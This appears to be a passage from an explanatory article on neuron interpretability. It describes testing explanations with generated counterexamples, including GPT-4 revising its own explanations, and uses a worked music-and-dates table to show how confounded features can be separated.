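Generated inputs can also test an explanation. OpenAI's announcement of the 2023 work describes asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to its own explanation, running them through the network, and having GPT-4 revise the explanation based on the activations. This raised the scores, but GPT-4's explanations were still worse than those written by people. Similarly, the recent macaque method tests a written guess about a neuron's preference by generating new images from it.

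Generated texts tend to reveal when an explanation is too broad, while natural texts that activate the unit tend to reveal when it is too narrow. Suppose a unit responds to the dates of battles and the explanation is "dates". A model asked to write texts that fit this explanation will soon produce the date of an appointment, which won't activate the unit. If the explanation is instead "the date of the Battle of Hastings", every generated text may activate the unit, and the explanation will seem perfect. But the natural texts that activate the unit will include the dates of other battles, which the explanation doesn't cover.

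Generated texts can bring confounding back, because a language model asked to write about one thing may also mention what usually accompanies it. Researchers can reduce this risk by asking for every combination of two features. For the earlier example of a unit that responds to music and dates, with an activation of m + d, they could request four texts:

| Text is about | m | d | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
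| Music and dates | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Music only | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Dates only | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An explanation that mentions only music predicts no activation for the third text, and the network's response would show the mistake. The researchers must first suspect that dates matter, and they could get that idea from the encyclopedia texts that activate the unit most.
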